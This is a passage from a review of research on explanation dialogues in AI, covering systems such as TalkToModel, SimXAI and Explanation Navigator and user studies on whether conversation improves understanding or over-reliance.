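They also compared the dialogues with one-shot model reconciliation on simulated users. They scored both methods by how similar the user's knowledge became to the system's, and the dialogues usually did better. In one large test, a dialogue raised the similarity by 45%, compared with 21% for a single explanation, but it took 120 moves. The score rises as the user is told more, so a full printout of the system's knowledge would score almost perfectly, whereas Chakraborti and colleagues tried to tell the user as little as necessary.

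A system can also use the objections in a dialogue to predict what the user thinks next. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) describes Persona, a program that keeps a probability for each possible user model and updates it after each argument. Suppose there are eight equally likely models, and an argument's premises are true in two of them. If the user's rating implies a probability of 0.67 that the argument is true, Persona gives those two models 0.335 each and divides the remaining 0.33 among the other six.

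People use rating scales differently, so Persona also learns from earlier rounds how each person's ratings relate to their beliefs. In a study with 184 participants, an AI assistant argued about whether a fictional venue suited a company event. The participants rated its arguments, picked counterarguments and ranked four views of the venue after each round. Persona predicted the next ranking better than versions without personal settings in rounds two to four, but not significantly better in round five. It was no better than a simple Bayesian update at estimating how much people believed particular arguments (p = 0.569). An ordinary user is unlikely to rank four views after every exchange, so outside a study Persona would have less data to learn from.

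### A language model between the user and the planner

Argument-based systems require both sides to express their beliefs in logic, which few users can do. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate the user's question into a question type and the goals it concerns. A separate program computes the answer, and the language model puts it into words. The study used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that current ones have long surpassed.

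In one example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. The program looks for the smallest sets of goals that conflict and the smallest sets that the parent could drop to resolve the conflicts. If the parent asks how to find time to cook, the program finds that the parent would have to drop the match, and the language model generates a reply advising the parent to cancel it.

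Fouilhé and colleagues gave 131 people a harder version with 19 goals, each worth points. Participants had 15 minutes to find the best combination. One group chose from a fixed set of questions and got answers from templates. The other group could type questions freely or pick ones that the language model suggested.

| | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 65 | 66 |
| Average score, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
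| Reached the maximum score | 13.8% | 15.2% |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but people rated the language model's explanations as more helpful. Those who used the language model asked half as many questions, partly because one question could cover what would otherwise take several. For instance, "Can I add any other goals?" made the program check every remaining goal. Participants in this group asked an average of 11.4 questions each, which led to 41.7 of these checks. Those who asked more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.33), but there was no such pattern in the template group. The conversations may have helped, or more motivated people may have both asked more and scored higher.

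The language model identified the question correctly in 91 of the 100 cases the researchers reviewed. They didn't measure whether its summaries of the answers were accurate. They had added suggested questions because people in a pilot study struggled to think of their own. Participants picked 62% of their questions from the suggestions, so many of the contrasts they asked about came from the system.

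The answers address the contrast but not necessarily the belief behind it. A parent who wrongly thinks the match finishes at five would learn from the list of conflicting goals that the match conflicts with dinner, but not when it finishes. A system using model reconciliation would look for that mistake if it had a model of what the parent believed.

### Choosing the words that help most

Cognitive scientists have modelled how people decide which mistake to correct. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, treat a "why" as evidence that something surprised the listener. The explainer gives more weight to beliefs that would make the event surprising, and less to beliefs that would have made the listener ask about something earlier. The explainer then values each possible remark u by how well it would prepare the listener for what happens:

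V(u) = E[p(e₀ | m_u) + γ p(e₁ | m_u) + γ² p(e₂ | m_u) + …]

Here m_u is the listener's model after hearing the remark, e₀ is the event they asked about, and e₁, e₂, … are the events that follow. Each p is the probability the listener would now give to that event. The factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later events count for less, and E averages over the models the listener might have.

A remark u also has a penalty, c(u), which increases with its length and with how much of it the listener already knows. The explainer chooses u with probability proportional to exp(β(V(u) − c(u))), where a higher β makes the best remark more likely.

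The planner can use this to answer "Why not the bridge?" when the driver could be either A or C. In a simplified example that leaves out later events, p is 1 if the hill road looks best after the remark and 0 if it doesn't. Each statement carries a penalty of 0.1, plus another 0.2 if the driver already knows it, and q is the probability that the driver is C.

- "The bridge is closed" is worth (1 − q) − 0.1, or 0.9 − q.
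- Adding that the hill road takes 30 minutes makes the remark worth 1 − 0.2 − 0.2(1 − q), or 0.6 + 0.2q.

The planner should give the longer answer when q, the probability that it is talking to C, is above 0.25, even though that answer may bore A.

Chandra and colleagues tested their account with a route problem. Alice is taking Bob to buy a snack, and he asks why they are going a particular way. She may need cash, and the main street, one of the shops or the bank may be closed. The researchers asked 100 people to choose which facts Alice should mention in 15 scenarios. The table shows how closely the full model and versions with one part removed matched those choices, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

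| Version of the model | Fit (r²) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.88 |
| Assumes Bob knows of no unusual circumstances | 0.86 |
| Ignores Bob's future confusion | 0.81 |
| No extra cost for telling Bob what he knows | 0.51 |

People clearly avoided telling Bob things he already knew. They also looked ahead, much as the planner would for driver C. In one scenario, Alice needs cash and the bank is closed, which fully explains the turn Bob asks about. People still had her mention that the main street was closed, because he would otherwise be puzzled later in the walk.

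Inferring Bob's beliefs from his questions made much less difference. It helped in a scenario where Bob said nothing about one turn but asked about the next, because his silence suggested that he already knew the reason for the first. In most scenarios, though, the explainer could assume Bob had heard no news and still choose much the same words. This is encouraging for systems with a poor user model, but it may not hold for subjects where people have more varied misconceptions than they do about a short walk.

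The same researchers are applying the idea to JavaScript, a programming language in which adding two empty lists gives an empty piece of text. Their tool looks for a misunderstanding of the language that would have led the programmer to expect a different result, then corrects it, without the programmer having to say what they expected.

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, judge an explanation by the decisions it leads to:

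goodness = expected reward after the explanation − expected reward without it

In one example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought but not which of them causes fires. He thinks four possibilities are equally likely: only thatch causes fires, only drought does, both are needed together, or either one is enough. He has a thatched roof himself and wants to replace it only if thatch causes fires.

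Thatch matters in three of the four possibilities Bob starts with. "Because the roof was thatched" rules out the possibility that only the drought matters, so he can be certain that thatch matters. "Because there was a drought" may be equally true, but it rules out the possibility that only the thatch matters, which lowers the probability that thatch matters from 3/4 to 2/3. The answer about the roof is better for Bob because of the decision he faces. Driver C would also gain something from hearing only about the bridge, but would save another ten minutes by hearing about the hill road too.

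When the explainer doesn't know what the listener has to decide, Harding and colleagues instead apply a general test of whether the listener could pick something to change that would alter the outcome. *Do as I explain* (Kirfel, Harding and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that people explain with the listener's choices in mind. The study varied the listener's goals and available actions across twelve conditions, and found that people preferred explanations that pointed to the most useful action. Like the study of Alice and Bob, it tested what explainers choose to say, not whether it helps a real listener.

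Both accounts assume a lot about the listener. The explainer needs to know which beliefs the listener might hold and how likely each is, and in Harding and colleagues' examples the explainer also knows the true situation and wants only to help. Chandra and colleagues assume that Bob believes what Alice tells him and can work out the best route from it. They give the example of a chess player who sacrifices a queen for a pawn. A friend who asks why may know the rules and see the whole board. That friend has no false belief to correct and needs to be shown the checkmate several moves later.

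## How do today's conversational systems adapt to the user?

A machine-learning model that predicts diabetes learns from past patients how to turn measurements such as age and blood glucose into a probability. Even its developers may be unable to tell from its internal numbers why it made a prediction, so another program has to work out an explanation before anyone can discuss it. Two common programs, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each feature (each item of input) contributed. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions for slightly altered versions of the case, while SHAP divides the prediction among the features. Other programs find counterfactuals, which are changes to the input that would have changed the result.

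For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who regularly used such programs. Twenty-four of the 26 disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation, and 24 disliked not knowing how accurate it was. Twenty-three wanted a system that kept track of the conversation, and 17 wanted it to choose the explanation method for them. That last wish is understandable, since only 11 knew the technical details of LIME and none knew those of any other method.

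The participants in the study by Lakkaraju and colleagues were imagining a future system, so their enthusiasm doesn't show that talking to one would help them. The main wishes listed in the paper also don't include an explanation fitted to what the user already knows.

### One question through TalkToModel

Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach's Glass-Box (2018) was an early system of this kind. *Beyond one-shot explanations* (Mindlin, Beer and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a voice assistant for people whose loan applications a model had declined. It answered with counterfactuals, so it might have told the bank's applicant that an income of $3,500 would have got her the full loan. Glass-Box made little use of earlier turns in the conversation. Sokol and Flach planned a user study, but their paper gives no results from it.

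TalkToModel was built to answer follow-up questions about any model that makes predictions from a table of data. In a diabetes example from *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022), the user asks about patients over 30, then asks how important body mass index is for "the over thirty group".

TalkToModel first translates the question into a small command language. This question needs two commands, one that selects the patients over 30 and one that ranks BMI among the features for those patients. The translator is T5, an early language model. For each new dataset, TalkToModel trains it on 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and commands, which the system generates by filling blanks in prepared sentences with names and values from the data. During translation, the system blocks any output that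 breaks the rules of the command language.

Next, TalkToModel chooses an explanation method. It runs LIME with four different settings and one version of SHAP, then tests each result by disturbing the features that it ranks highest. If a method has found the features that really matter, small random changes to them should move the prediction a lot. For a patient x and a predicted probability f(x), the score is

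fudge(k) = average of |f(x) − f(x with noise added to the top k features)|

faithfulness = fudge(1) + fudge(2) + … + fudge(K)

K is half the number of features, or 4 for the eight features in the diabetes data. Suppose one method ranks glucose first and another ranks age first. If noise in glucose moves the prediction by 0.03 on average and noise in age moves it by 0.01, the first method has the higher score so far. The system uses the method with the highest total and breaks near-ties in favour of the one with more stable rankings. The chosen method is only the best of five, though, and the printed reply doesn't include its score.

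Finally, TalkToModel puts the result into a template. BMI, with an average rank of 2.86 out of eight (95% confidence interval 2.685 to 3.035), appears in the reply as "highly important". When the user asks which two features matter more "for these people", TalkToModel runs a command that retrieves the last selection, the patients over 30. The answer is glucose and the pedigree function, a score for family history of diabetes.

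The system fits its answer to the question and to the earlier turns, but it has no user model. A nurse and a statistician who asked about BMI would get the same sentence, with the same confidence interval.

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard. Forty-five healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning each answered five questions with TalkToModel and five with the dashboard.

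| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Questions healthcare workers answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Questions machine-learning group answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 159 seconds | 76 seconds |

A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for patient 49. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes on the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for a single prediction, which took several menu steps to answer. The study shows that people found facts about the model faster and more reliably by asking for them than by using the dashboard, but it didn't test whether they could then predict the model's behaviour on their own.

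### Fifteen systems and many "why" questions

Mindlin and colleagues reviewed the systems that could hold explanation dialogues. Their search found 1,177 unique records, from which they read 87 papers in full and kept 15. TalkToModel isn't among the 15, although it does much of what they were looking for.

Twelve of the 15 systems answered "why" questions. Only four answered "why not" questions, although people who ask "why" usually have an alternative in mind. Only one covered how well the model performed, and none could explain which changes to a case would leave the prediction unchanged. All 15 used templates or other fixed forms for their answers.

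The review found little adaptation to individuals. One treatment-recommending system asked patients about their health before the main dialogue, and another system asked hotel guests which aspects of a hotel they cared about most. Two distinguished between categories of user, which amounts to using stereotypes. None could detect a false assumption in a question, which McCoy's ROMPER was designed to do in the 1980s. Only one of the 15 systems had an objective test of whether its explanations helped, and they made no significant difference to how well people performed a task with a robot.

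Mindlin and colleagues ran their literature search on 2 February 2023, so their survey describes the field just before language models transformed it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives (2026)* cites two newer surveys from 2025, one by Ahsan Bilal and colleagues and one by Matteo Silvestri and colleagues. They cover the use of language models in explainable AI and the explanatory narratives these models generate.

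### What language models changed

A language model can replace most of the parts that developers had to build for TalkToModel. In *SimXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one small language model in place of TalkToModel's translator and templates, and kept its explanation programs unchanged.

| Job | Original TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the question | T5, trained separately for each dataset | A general model that reads descriptions of the available functions |
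| Resolve words such as "it" | Special commands for the last selection or operation | The model reads the conversation so far |
| Compute the explanation | Explanation programs | The same programs |
| Word the answer | Templates | The language model |

SimXAI offers the language model 11 functions, such as getting a prediction, explaining it, or finding a change that would alter it. The model picks a function and fills in the details from the question and the earlier conversation, asking the user for anything missing. It then runs the function and puts the result into words.

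One function explains why the system didn't make a prediction the user expected, and it requires that expected prediction, called the foil, as an input. If the user asks "Why not low risk?", the model can fill in the foil immediately. A bare "Why?" also fits the ordinary explanation function, which needs no foil, so the model could call that function without ever obtaining the prediction the user expected.

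Nguyen and colleagues asked 30 people without specialist training to use both versions on the diabetes data. They answered 92.1% of questions correctly with SimXAI and 59.0% with the original. They also needed about half as many turns per correct answer with SimXAI (1.32 compared with 2.70).

The original did much worse here than in the study by Slack and colleagues, where healthcare workers got about 79% right even if unanswered questions count as wrong. This is probably partly because Nguyen and colleagues included questions that took several turns to answer, and the original had trouble with context. Their study is therefore a good test of whether a system can follow a conversation, but like the study by Slack and colleagues, it measured whether people could find an answer while using the system.

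The language model also brings a new risk because, unlike a template, it can change an explanation while wording it, for example by adding a reason that the program never found. In tests on two subjects, 93.6% and 91.5% of SimXAI's replies kept to what the function had returned. Even those replies would repeat any errors the explanation program had made.

Letting users judge the answers wouldn't solve this. Nguyen and colleagues criticise another recent system, ECHO, whose developers suggest that the language model can keep trying until the user is satisfied. A user who doesn't know how the model works may well be satisfied by an answer that is plausible but wrong.

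A language model can draw on material other than a list of important features. Kalo, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, describe a chatbot that uses records of where a system's data came from and how the system processed it. From these records, the chatbot can explain that a category called "Oscar-winning actor" came from positive examples such as Meryl Streep and negative ones such as Keanu Reeves. When the user asks about someone who won an Oscar for something other than acting, the chatbot says that its records don't cover this.

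Kalo and colleagues tested the chatbot on six simulated users, including a business strategist and a curious citizen. A language model played each user, and another graded the dialogues. The grades for how well the chatbot suited the user ranged from 3.8 to 4.2 out of 5, but they are weak evidence because no real users took part.

### Changing the words or changing the facts

A language model can also word the same explanation differently for different people, which templates did badly. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which programs first explain a prediction, experts can then refine the explanation, and a language model rewords it for people without technical knowledge.

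A system can adapt an explanation's style, meaning its vocabulary, sentence length, tone and analogies, or its content, meaning which facts it includes given what the user doesn't know. Suppose a bank refuses a loan and tells the applicant that repayments would take 47% of her income. "Nearly half your pay would go on loans" is easier to read, but it gives her the same fact. If she doesn't know that the bank's limit is 40%, she still can't see why it refused her. An applicant who works in a bank would understand the original wording, but she may need to be told the limit just as much.

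*ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether language models can adapt explanations to the user. The researchers had GPT-4 generate about 30,000 questions from 50 examples, then removed duplicates and questions that were too specialised. This left 13,392 questions, such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?". They asked language models to answer each one for adults with an elementary, high-school or graduate education.

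Joshi and colleagues wrote their GPT-4 prompt to change the knowledge in the answer, not just its style. GPT-4 had been adding phrases such as "playing in the park" to its elementary answers, so they told it to leave out ornamental words. They suggest that a high-school student who asks why the sky is blue may be content to hear that sunlight scatters when it hits air molecules, while a physics graduate may also want to know that the scattering is proportional to the inverse fourth power of the wavelength. But the model chooses this extra fact for graduates in general, so the education level works as a stereotype.

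People acting as educators then read GPT-4's answers to 400 of the questions, without knowing the intended level, and picked the level that each answer suited. The majority choice matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Most answers seemed right for high school, whatever their intended level. For answers that humans had collected, the majority choice matched 79% of the time.

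Joshi and colleagues describe these collectors as lay people, but they were the researchers themselves. They searched the web for answers to 40 questions, using the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five for the elementary level, blogs and general web pages for high school, and journals for graduates. The 79% therefore measures how well text fits an audience when someone wrote it for roughly that audience and two people then chose it carefully. Raters may also have recognised a journal extract by its style alone.

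In a second study, people at each level of education judged whether an answer told them something new and connected with what they already knew. They found GPT-4's answers about 20% less suited to their needs than the collected answers, and the gap was largest for people with high-school and graduate backgrounds.

GPT-4's answers did get longer as the user's education level rose, averaging 4.6 sentences for elementary, 7.1 for high school and 8.5 for graduates. But their reading difficulty overlapped heavily across levels, as it did for three other families of models. Joshi and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from 2023, and current models may well do better. The prompt also stated the user's level, which a chatbot normally has to infer.

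*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation (2026)* describes language models that explained recommendations to users. When the prompt said that the reader knew about recommender systems, the explanations often used more technical terms, such as "collaborative filtering" (recommending what similar people liked). But adding information about the system to the prompt changed the reading difficulty more than stating the reader's expertise did.

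### Checking understanding without using the answer

In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would ask questions to find out what someone didn't know, and whether it would use the replies. They analysed conversations between 277 people and Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024. Each person had up to 15 minutes to learn about black holes, the sleep cycle or the board game Quarto.

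Some prompts only instructed the model to act as an explainer. Others also instructed it to monitor the person's understanding, by asking questions that reveal gaps, and to adjust its explanations and level of help accordingly. Educators call this monitoring and adjustment scaffolding.

With the longer prompt, the model tested people's prior knowledge and checked their understanding more often, and it gave shorter replies. People sent more messages (9.3 compared with 8.2) and did more of the explaining themselves. They also rated the model as better at building the explanation with them.

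| After the conversation | Simple prompt | Prompt to monitor and adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the topic answered correctly | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Questions about applying it answered correctly | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Rating for building the explanation together, out of 5 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

Only the difference in ratings was statistically significant. With the longer prompt, more people scored very well on the topic questions but more also scored badly, so Fichtel and colleagues suggest that it helped some people. People who explained more themselves tended to score higher, though the correlation was weak (0.16). Explaining may help, or people who understand a topic may have more to say about it. A test of knowledge before the conversation could have helped to separate these two possibilities, but there was none.

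Fichtel and colleagues compared the reading difficulty of the model's explanations before and after someone signalled confusion, using the 14 conversations with the longer prompt in which this happened. On average, reading difficulty fell by 15.0% for sleep and 13.8% for black holes but rose by 37.8% for Quarto, and the change varied widely between conversations. The researchers conclude that the model monitored people to some extent but adjusted to them inconsistently.

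However, reading difficulty measures style, so it can't show whether the model adapted the content. Suppose a Quarto player is confused because they don't know that the opponent chooses their piece. Explaining this rule might take longer sentences and so count as a failure to adapt, while repeating the earlier explanation in shorter sentences would count as a success without helping the player. The researchers also read nine conversations closely and found that the model adapted only superficially. The person often had to do extra work to show the model what they needed.

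These tests show that language models adapt their style, but unreliably. They give little evidence that models choose facts to fill gaps in a particular person's knowledge, but they were poorly designed to detect this. A better test would quiz each person first, then check whether the explanation covers what they got wrong and skips what they got right. The models tested by Joshi and colleagues and by Fichtel and colleagues are also well behind today's best, which may already choose facts to suit the person.

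### Supplying the fact behind a misreading

The clearest case of adapting content is a system whose designers listed in advance the facts people tend to lack. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) began *Explanation Navigator* by interviewing nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Each person saw three explanations of one applicant's score: the contribution of each feature, the smallest changes that would raise the score enough, and curves showing how changing one feature would affect the score.

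People read these correctly when the explanation contained the answer. When it didn't, they rarely noticed, and made up a rule for getting an answer from it. All nine judged a feature's importance from the shape or size of its curve. But a steep curve only means that changing the feature would change the score. The applicant's present value could still be an ordinary one that did little to raise or lower the score.

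Showing all three explanations together didn't reliably correct such mistakes. Neither did a chatbot that answered each question with the right kind of explanation. One participant, after seeing the correct ranking of features, still preferred to read the ranking from the curves. The chatbot had only supplied the right answer, whereas McCoy had noticed that experts try to refute whatever led to a mistake.

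In Explanation Navigator, a language model works out what the user wants to know and compares this with a prepared entry about the explanation on the screen. The entry covers the explanation's purpose, how it works and which conclusions it doesn't support. If the screen shows curves and the user asks which feature mattered most, the system explains why the curves can't show this. It then presents each feature's contribution, which an ordinary explanation program has computed.

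Xuan and colleagues tested this online with 316 people. One group saw only an explanation with a short note about what it communicates. A second group could also question a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third used the full system. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without using the chatbot.

| Type of explanation | Explanation only | Limits pointed out | Limits and a second explanation |
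|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each feature | 49.3% correct | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Curves | 40.1% correct | 49.2% | 72.0% |

The right answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who had spent several minutes hearing what an explanation couldn't show may have become more willing to choose that option. That alone should have made them do worse on the other four questions, but they did better. Among people who saw the contributions, accuracy on those four rose from 67.6% with the explanation alone to 80.4% with the full system.

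The groups with a chatbot also spent about six minutes longer on the study than the group without one, so the fairest comparison is between the two chatbots, where the times were almost equal. The second explanation added 14.5 percentage points for contributions and 22.7 for curves. The study can't show how much the correction itself added, because no group used a chatbot that gave the second explanation without the correction. The only evidence about the correction's own effect comes from the nine interviews.

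The system relies on the question alone to infer what a user doesn't understand. A data scientist who understands the curves and asks about importance only to see the next chart would presumably get the same correction as a beginner. The prepared entries include misreadings from the interviews, much as PROUST relied on a library of known bugs, so the system could miss a misunderstanding that nobody anticipated. A record of what each user has already shown they understand, like the one in SNAPE-PM, would let the system skip the correction for the data scientist and keep it for the beginner.

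## Do users understand a system better after a conversation?

People who used Explanation Navigator answered more questions correctly afterwards, but few developers of explanation dialogues have tested what users learn. The trials of EDGE and TalkToModel, for example, did not measure it.

Conversation might help people understand a system because they can ask questions, which a fixed text doesn't allow, or because the explanation is fitted to what they already know. These features are separate, since TalkToModel answered questions without modelling its users, while TAILOR fitted a description to its reader but took no questions. People may also enjoy either feature without learning from it. An experiment that compares an adaptive chatbot with a printed page can't separate these effects.

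### Predicting what the system will do

In a simulation test, users predict what the system will do on new cases. Suppose the bank has explained its refusal to the applicant. A researcher then describes another customer, whose repayments would take 38% of his income and whose account is two months old. The system will grant him the full loan, because account age matters only when repayments exceed the 40% limit. If the applicant has concluded that the bank refuses all new customers, she will predict a refusal, even if she believes she understood the explanation.

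People can predict some of a system's decisions by common sense, so a good test also measures how well they predict before they hear any explanation. A correct prediction doesn't prove that the user knows why the system made that decision. Even someone who can predict every decision may not notice when the system is wrong.

Asking people whether they understood is much easier than testing them, but their answers can be misleading, as *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) shows. The study's 120 participants saw heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that mattered most to an image classifier. Half saw heatmaps produced by a method called LIME, and the rest saw heatmaps produced by another, Grad-CAM. Participants compared three classifiers that had given identical answers on five pictures and, using only the heatmaps, had to choose the one that would be most accurate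 on other pictures. For instance, a good classifier might recognise a Siamese cat by its head and body, while a worse one might also rely on the background.

Half of the participants then discussed the heatmaps in a text chat. They believed the chat was automated, but a human expert typed the replies. The other half reread the material for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation. Everyone then repeated the test and rated their understanding and their trust in the heatmaps from 1 to 7.

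| Heatmaps | Activity | Correct choices | Self-rated understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Conversation | 38% → 53% | 4.03 → 5.30 | 4.15 → 4.92 |
| LIME | Rereading | 37% → 40% | 4.57 → 4.60 | 4.37 → 4.36 |
| Grad-CAM | Conversation | 82% → 92% | 4.17 → 5.43 | 4.40 → 5.19 |
| Grad-CAM | Rereading | 81% → 79% | 4.07 → 4.40 | 4.22 → 4.42 |

Before the conversations, the LIME and Grad-CAM groups rated their understanding almost equally, but the Grad-CAM group chose correctly 82% of the time and the LIME group did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. After the conversation, the LIME group felt much more confident but was still wrong almost half the time. Judging by the ratings alone, both kinds of heatmap would have seemed to work about equally well.

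The conversations improved people's choices, but they also gave them new information. Participants asked 397 questions, many of them about basics such as what a deep learning model is or how a heatmap is made. The group that reread the material had nobody to answer such questions. The expert could also adapt to each person, so the experiment does not separate the effects of interaction, adaptation and extra information. A good written introduction to heatmaps might have worked just as well.

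### Reading every explanation or choosing from a list

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment to separate the effect of interaction from that of extra information. They recruited 200 people without specialist knowledge, who had to learn how a model uses attributes such as age, occupation and investment gains to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

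The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants judged ten people's incomes without help, which measured their intuition.
2. They studied ten more people. For each one, they made a guess, saw the model's prediction, and received explanations. They then predicted the model's answer for a slightly altered version of that person.
3. They saw the ten people from the first phase again and predicted the model's answers, with no explanations to help them.

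In the second phase, the static group got a report containing every explanation. The interactive group chose questions from a list and got the answers in a chat window. They could ask, for example, which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one attribute changed. Both groups had the same explanations available.

The groups started out with similar intuition, but the interactive group did better in the final test (p = 0.004). Mindlin and colleagues don't give an effect size, but their test statistic, U = 998 for groups of 53 and 54 people, allows an estimate:

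1 − 998 ÷ (53 × 54) = 0.65

If you picked one person at random from each group, the interactive user would score higher about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the format made no difference. The p-value seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.007, which is still strong evidence of a difference.

The interactive group did not rate its understanding higher, feel more confident, or predict better during the second phase. Anyone relying on the ratings would have missed a real benefit. In contrast, Zhang and colleagues' LIME group overestimated how much they understood.

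Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of the 200 participants, which is a weakness of the study. They excluded people who didn't finish, rushed, or failed attention checks, as well as anyone who justified a final prediction by "work-life balance", a random attribute added as a decoy. But someone who thinks the decoy matters has misunderstood the model. The static report always listed it as the least important attribute, while interactive users would learn this only by asking a suitable question. If more interactive users than static-report users relied on the decoy, excluding them would have made the interactive group's understanding look better than it was.

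The task was also fairly easy to learn. Mindlin and colleagues first used diabetes data in a trial run with 80 computer science students. The students struggled with the medical terms and couldn't remember the numerical thresholds, and the test cases were too different from the ones they had studied. The researchers therefore switched to data on income, which people already have some sense of, and made the practice cases more alike. These changes were sensible because they made any learning easier to detect, but the benefit of a conversation may be smaller for a model that predicts diabetes.

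### Users who choose poor questions

Being able to ask questions helps only if people ask useful ones. Mindlin and colleagues compared the 15 interactive users who scored highest with the 15 who scored lowest. The highest scorers typically began by asking which attributes mattered most, then asked what would happen if one of them changed. The lowest scorers more often started by asking about a single attribute, without knowing whether it was important, and asked fewer questions overall. Across the interactive group, people who asked more about particular attributes tended to score higher (r = 0.51).

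Motivation may explain this correlation, as in Fouilhé and colleagues' study. Both the best and the weakest users rated the answers about changing one attribute as the least useful, although the best users relied on them heavily. People may be poor judges of which explanations teach them something. Mindlin and colleagues' system had no user model and answered whichever questions people chose. A system that detected a user starting with an unimportant attribute could suggest an overview first.

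More control can also make an explanation harder to use. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) note that interactive explanations in earlier experiments often gave people more information than static ones. They tried to keep the information equal and vary only who controlled the explanations. Their 64 participants, all students of technical subjects, spent 30 minutes studying an artificial model with five unnamed features, A to E, of which only A, B and C affected the outcome.

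All participants could select a case and repeatedly ask for ten counterfactuals. In one group, the settings for generating these stayed fixed. In another, the computer varied at random which features the counterfactuals tended to change. The third group used sliders to control which features tended to change. Participants then said which features mattered, predicted decisions on new cases, and chose the change most likely to reverse a decision.

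Objective understanding and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. People with fixed settings rated their own understanding highest, and those with sliders reported the most mental effort and frustration. With only about 21 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also had no group that only read a report, so it tested the effect of giving people more control over an explanation that was already interactive.

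Sliders are most useful to someone who has a hypothesis to test, for example that a particular feature doesn't matter. A list of questions gives beginners some idea of what to ask, which may be why Mindlin and colleagues found a benefit and Kölmel and colleagues did not.

Earlier experiments also disagree. Kölmel and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues (2019) found better understanding with interactive explanations, though people took longer. Bove and colleagues (2022) found greater satisfaction but no better understanding. Bertrand and colleagues (2023) reviewed 48 studies in *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*. They conclude that interactive explanations seem more useful to people and improve the joint performance of person and AI, but take more time. They found contradictory evidence on mental effort and overconfidence.

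People can perform better with an AI without understanding it any better. If the AI is usually right, they can improve their results by doing whatever it recommends. An experiment that tests understanding therefore has to include cases where the AI is wrong.

### Trusting an assistant that is wrong

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an experiment in which 306 people decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer. The first group got no explanations. The second could look through five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, and the third got the same kinds from a chatbot by clicking on questions. The fourth group's chatbot also steered people towards the three features they had said mattered most to them.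 The fifth group could type questions to an assistant based on GPT-4.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot | Chatbot that steers | GPT-4 assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Changed a wrong answer when the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |

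Every kind of explanation made people more likely to give up a correct answer when the AI disagreed. The effect was strongest with the GPT-4 assistant, whose users kept only 11% of their correct answers in these cases, significantly fewer than dashboard users. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group would have done better by always following the AI.

He et al. found no significant difference in understanding between people who used the dashboard and people who used the two simpler chatbots. By their objective measure, people with the GPT-4 assistant understood the AI significantly less well than those with the dashboard or either simpler chatbot. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that conversation improved understanding compared with the dashboard.

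That measure also has a problem. He and colleagues asked people which three features had most influenced their own decision, then compared the answers with the features that mattered most to the AI. Someone who understood that the AI relied on credit history, but thought income was more important, would get a low score. The figures on reliance are more convincing because they record what people did when the AI was wrong. But He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group in a follow-up they hadn't originally planned, so its participants may have differed from the others.

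He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something more deeply than they do. Fluent answers could strengthen this illusion. People who felt they understood the AI better also tended to over-rely on it, which is another reason to distrust self-ratings. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a newer assistant that explains more fluently could be even more persuasive when the AI is wrong.

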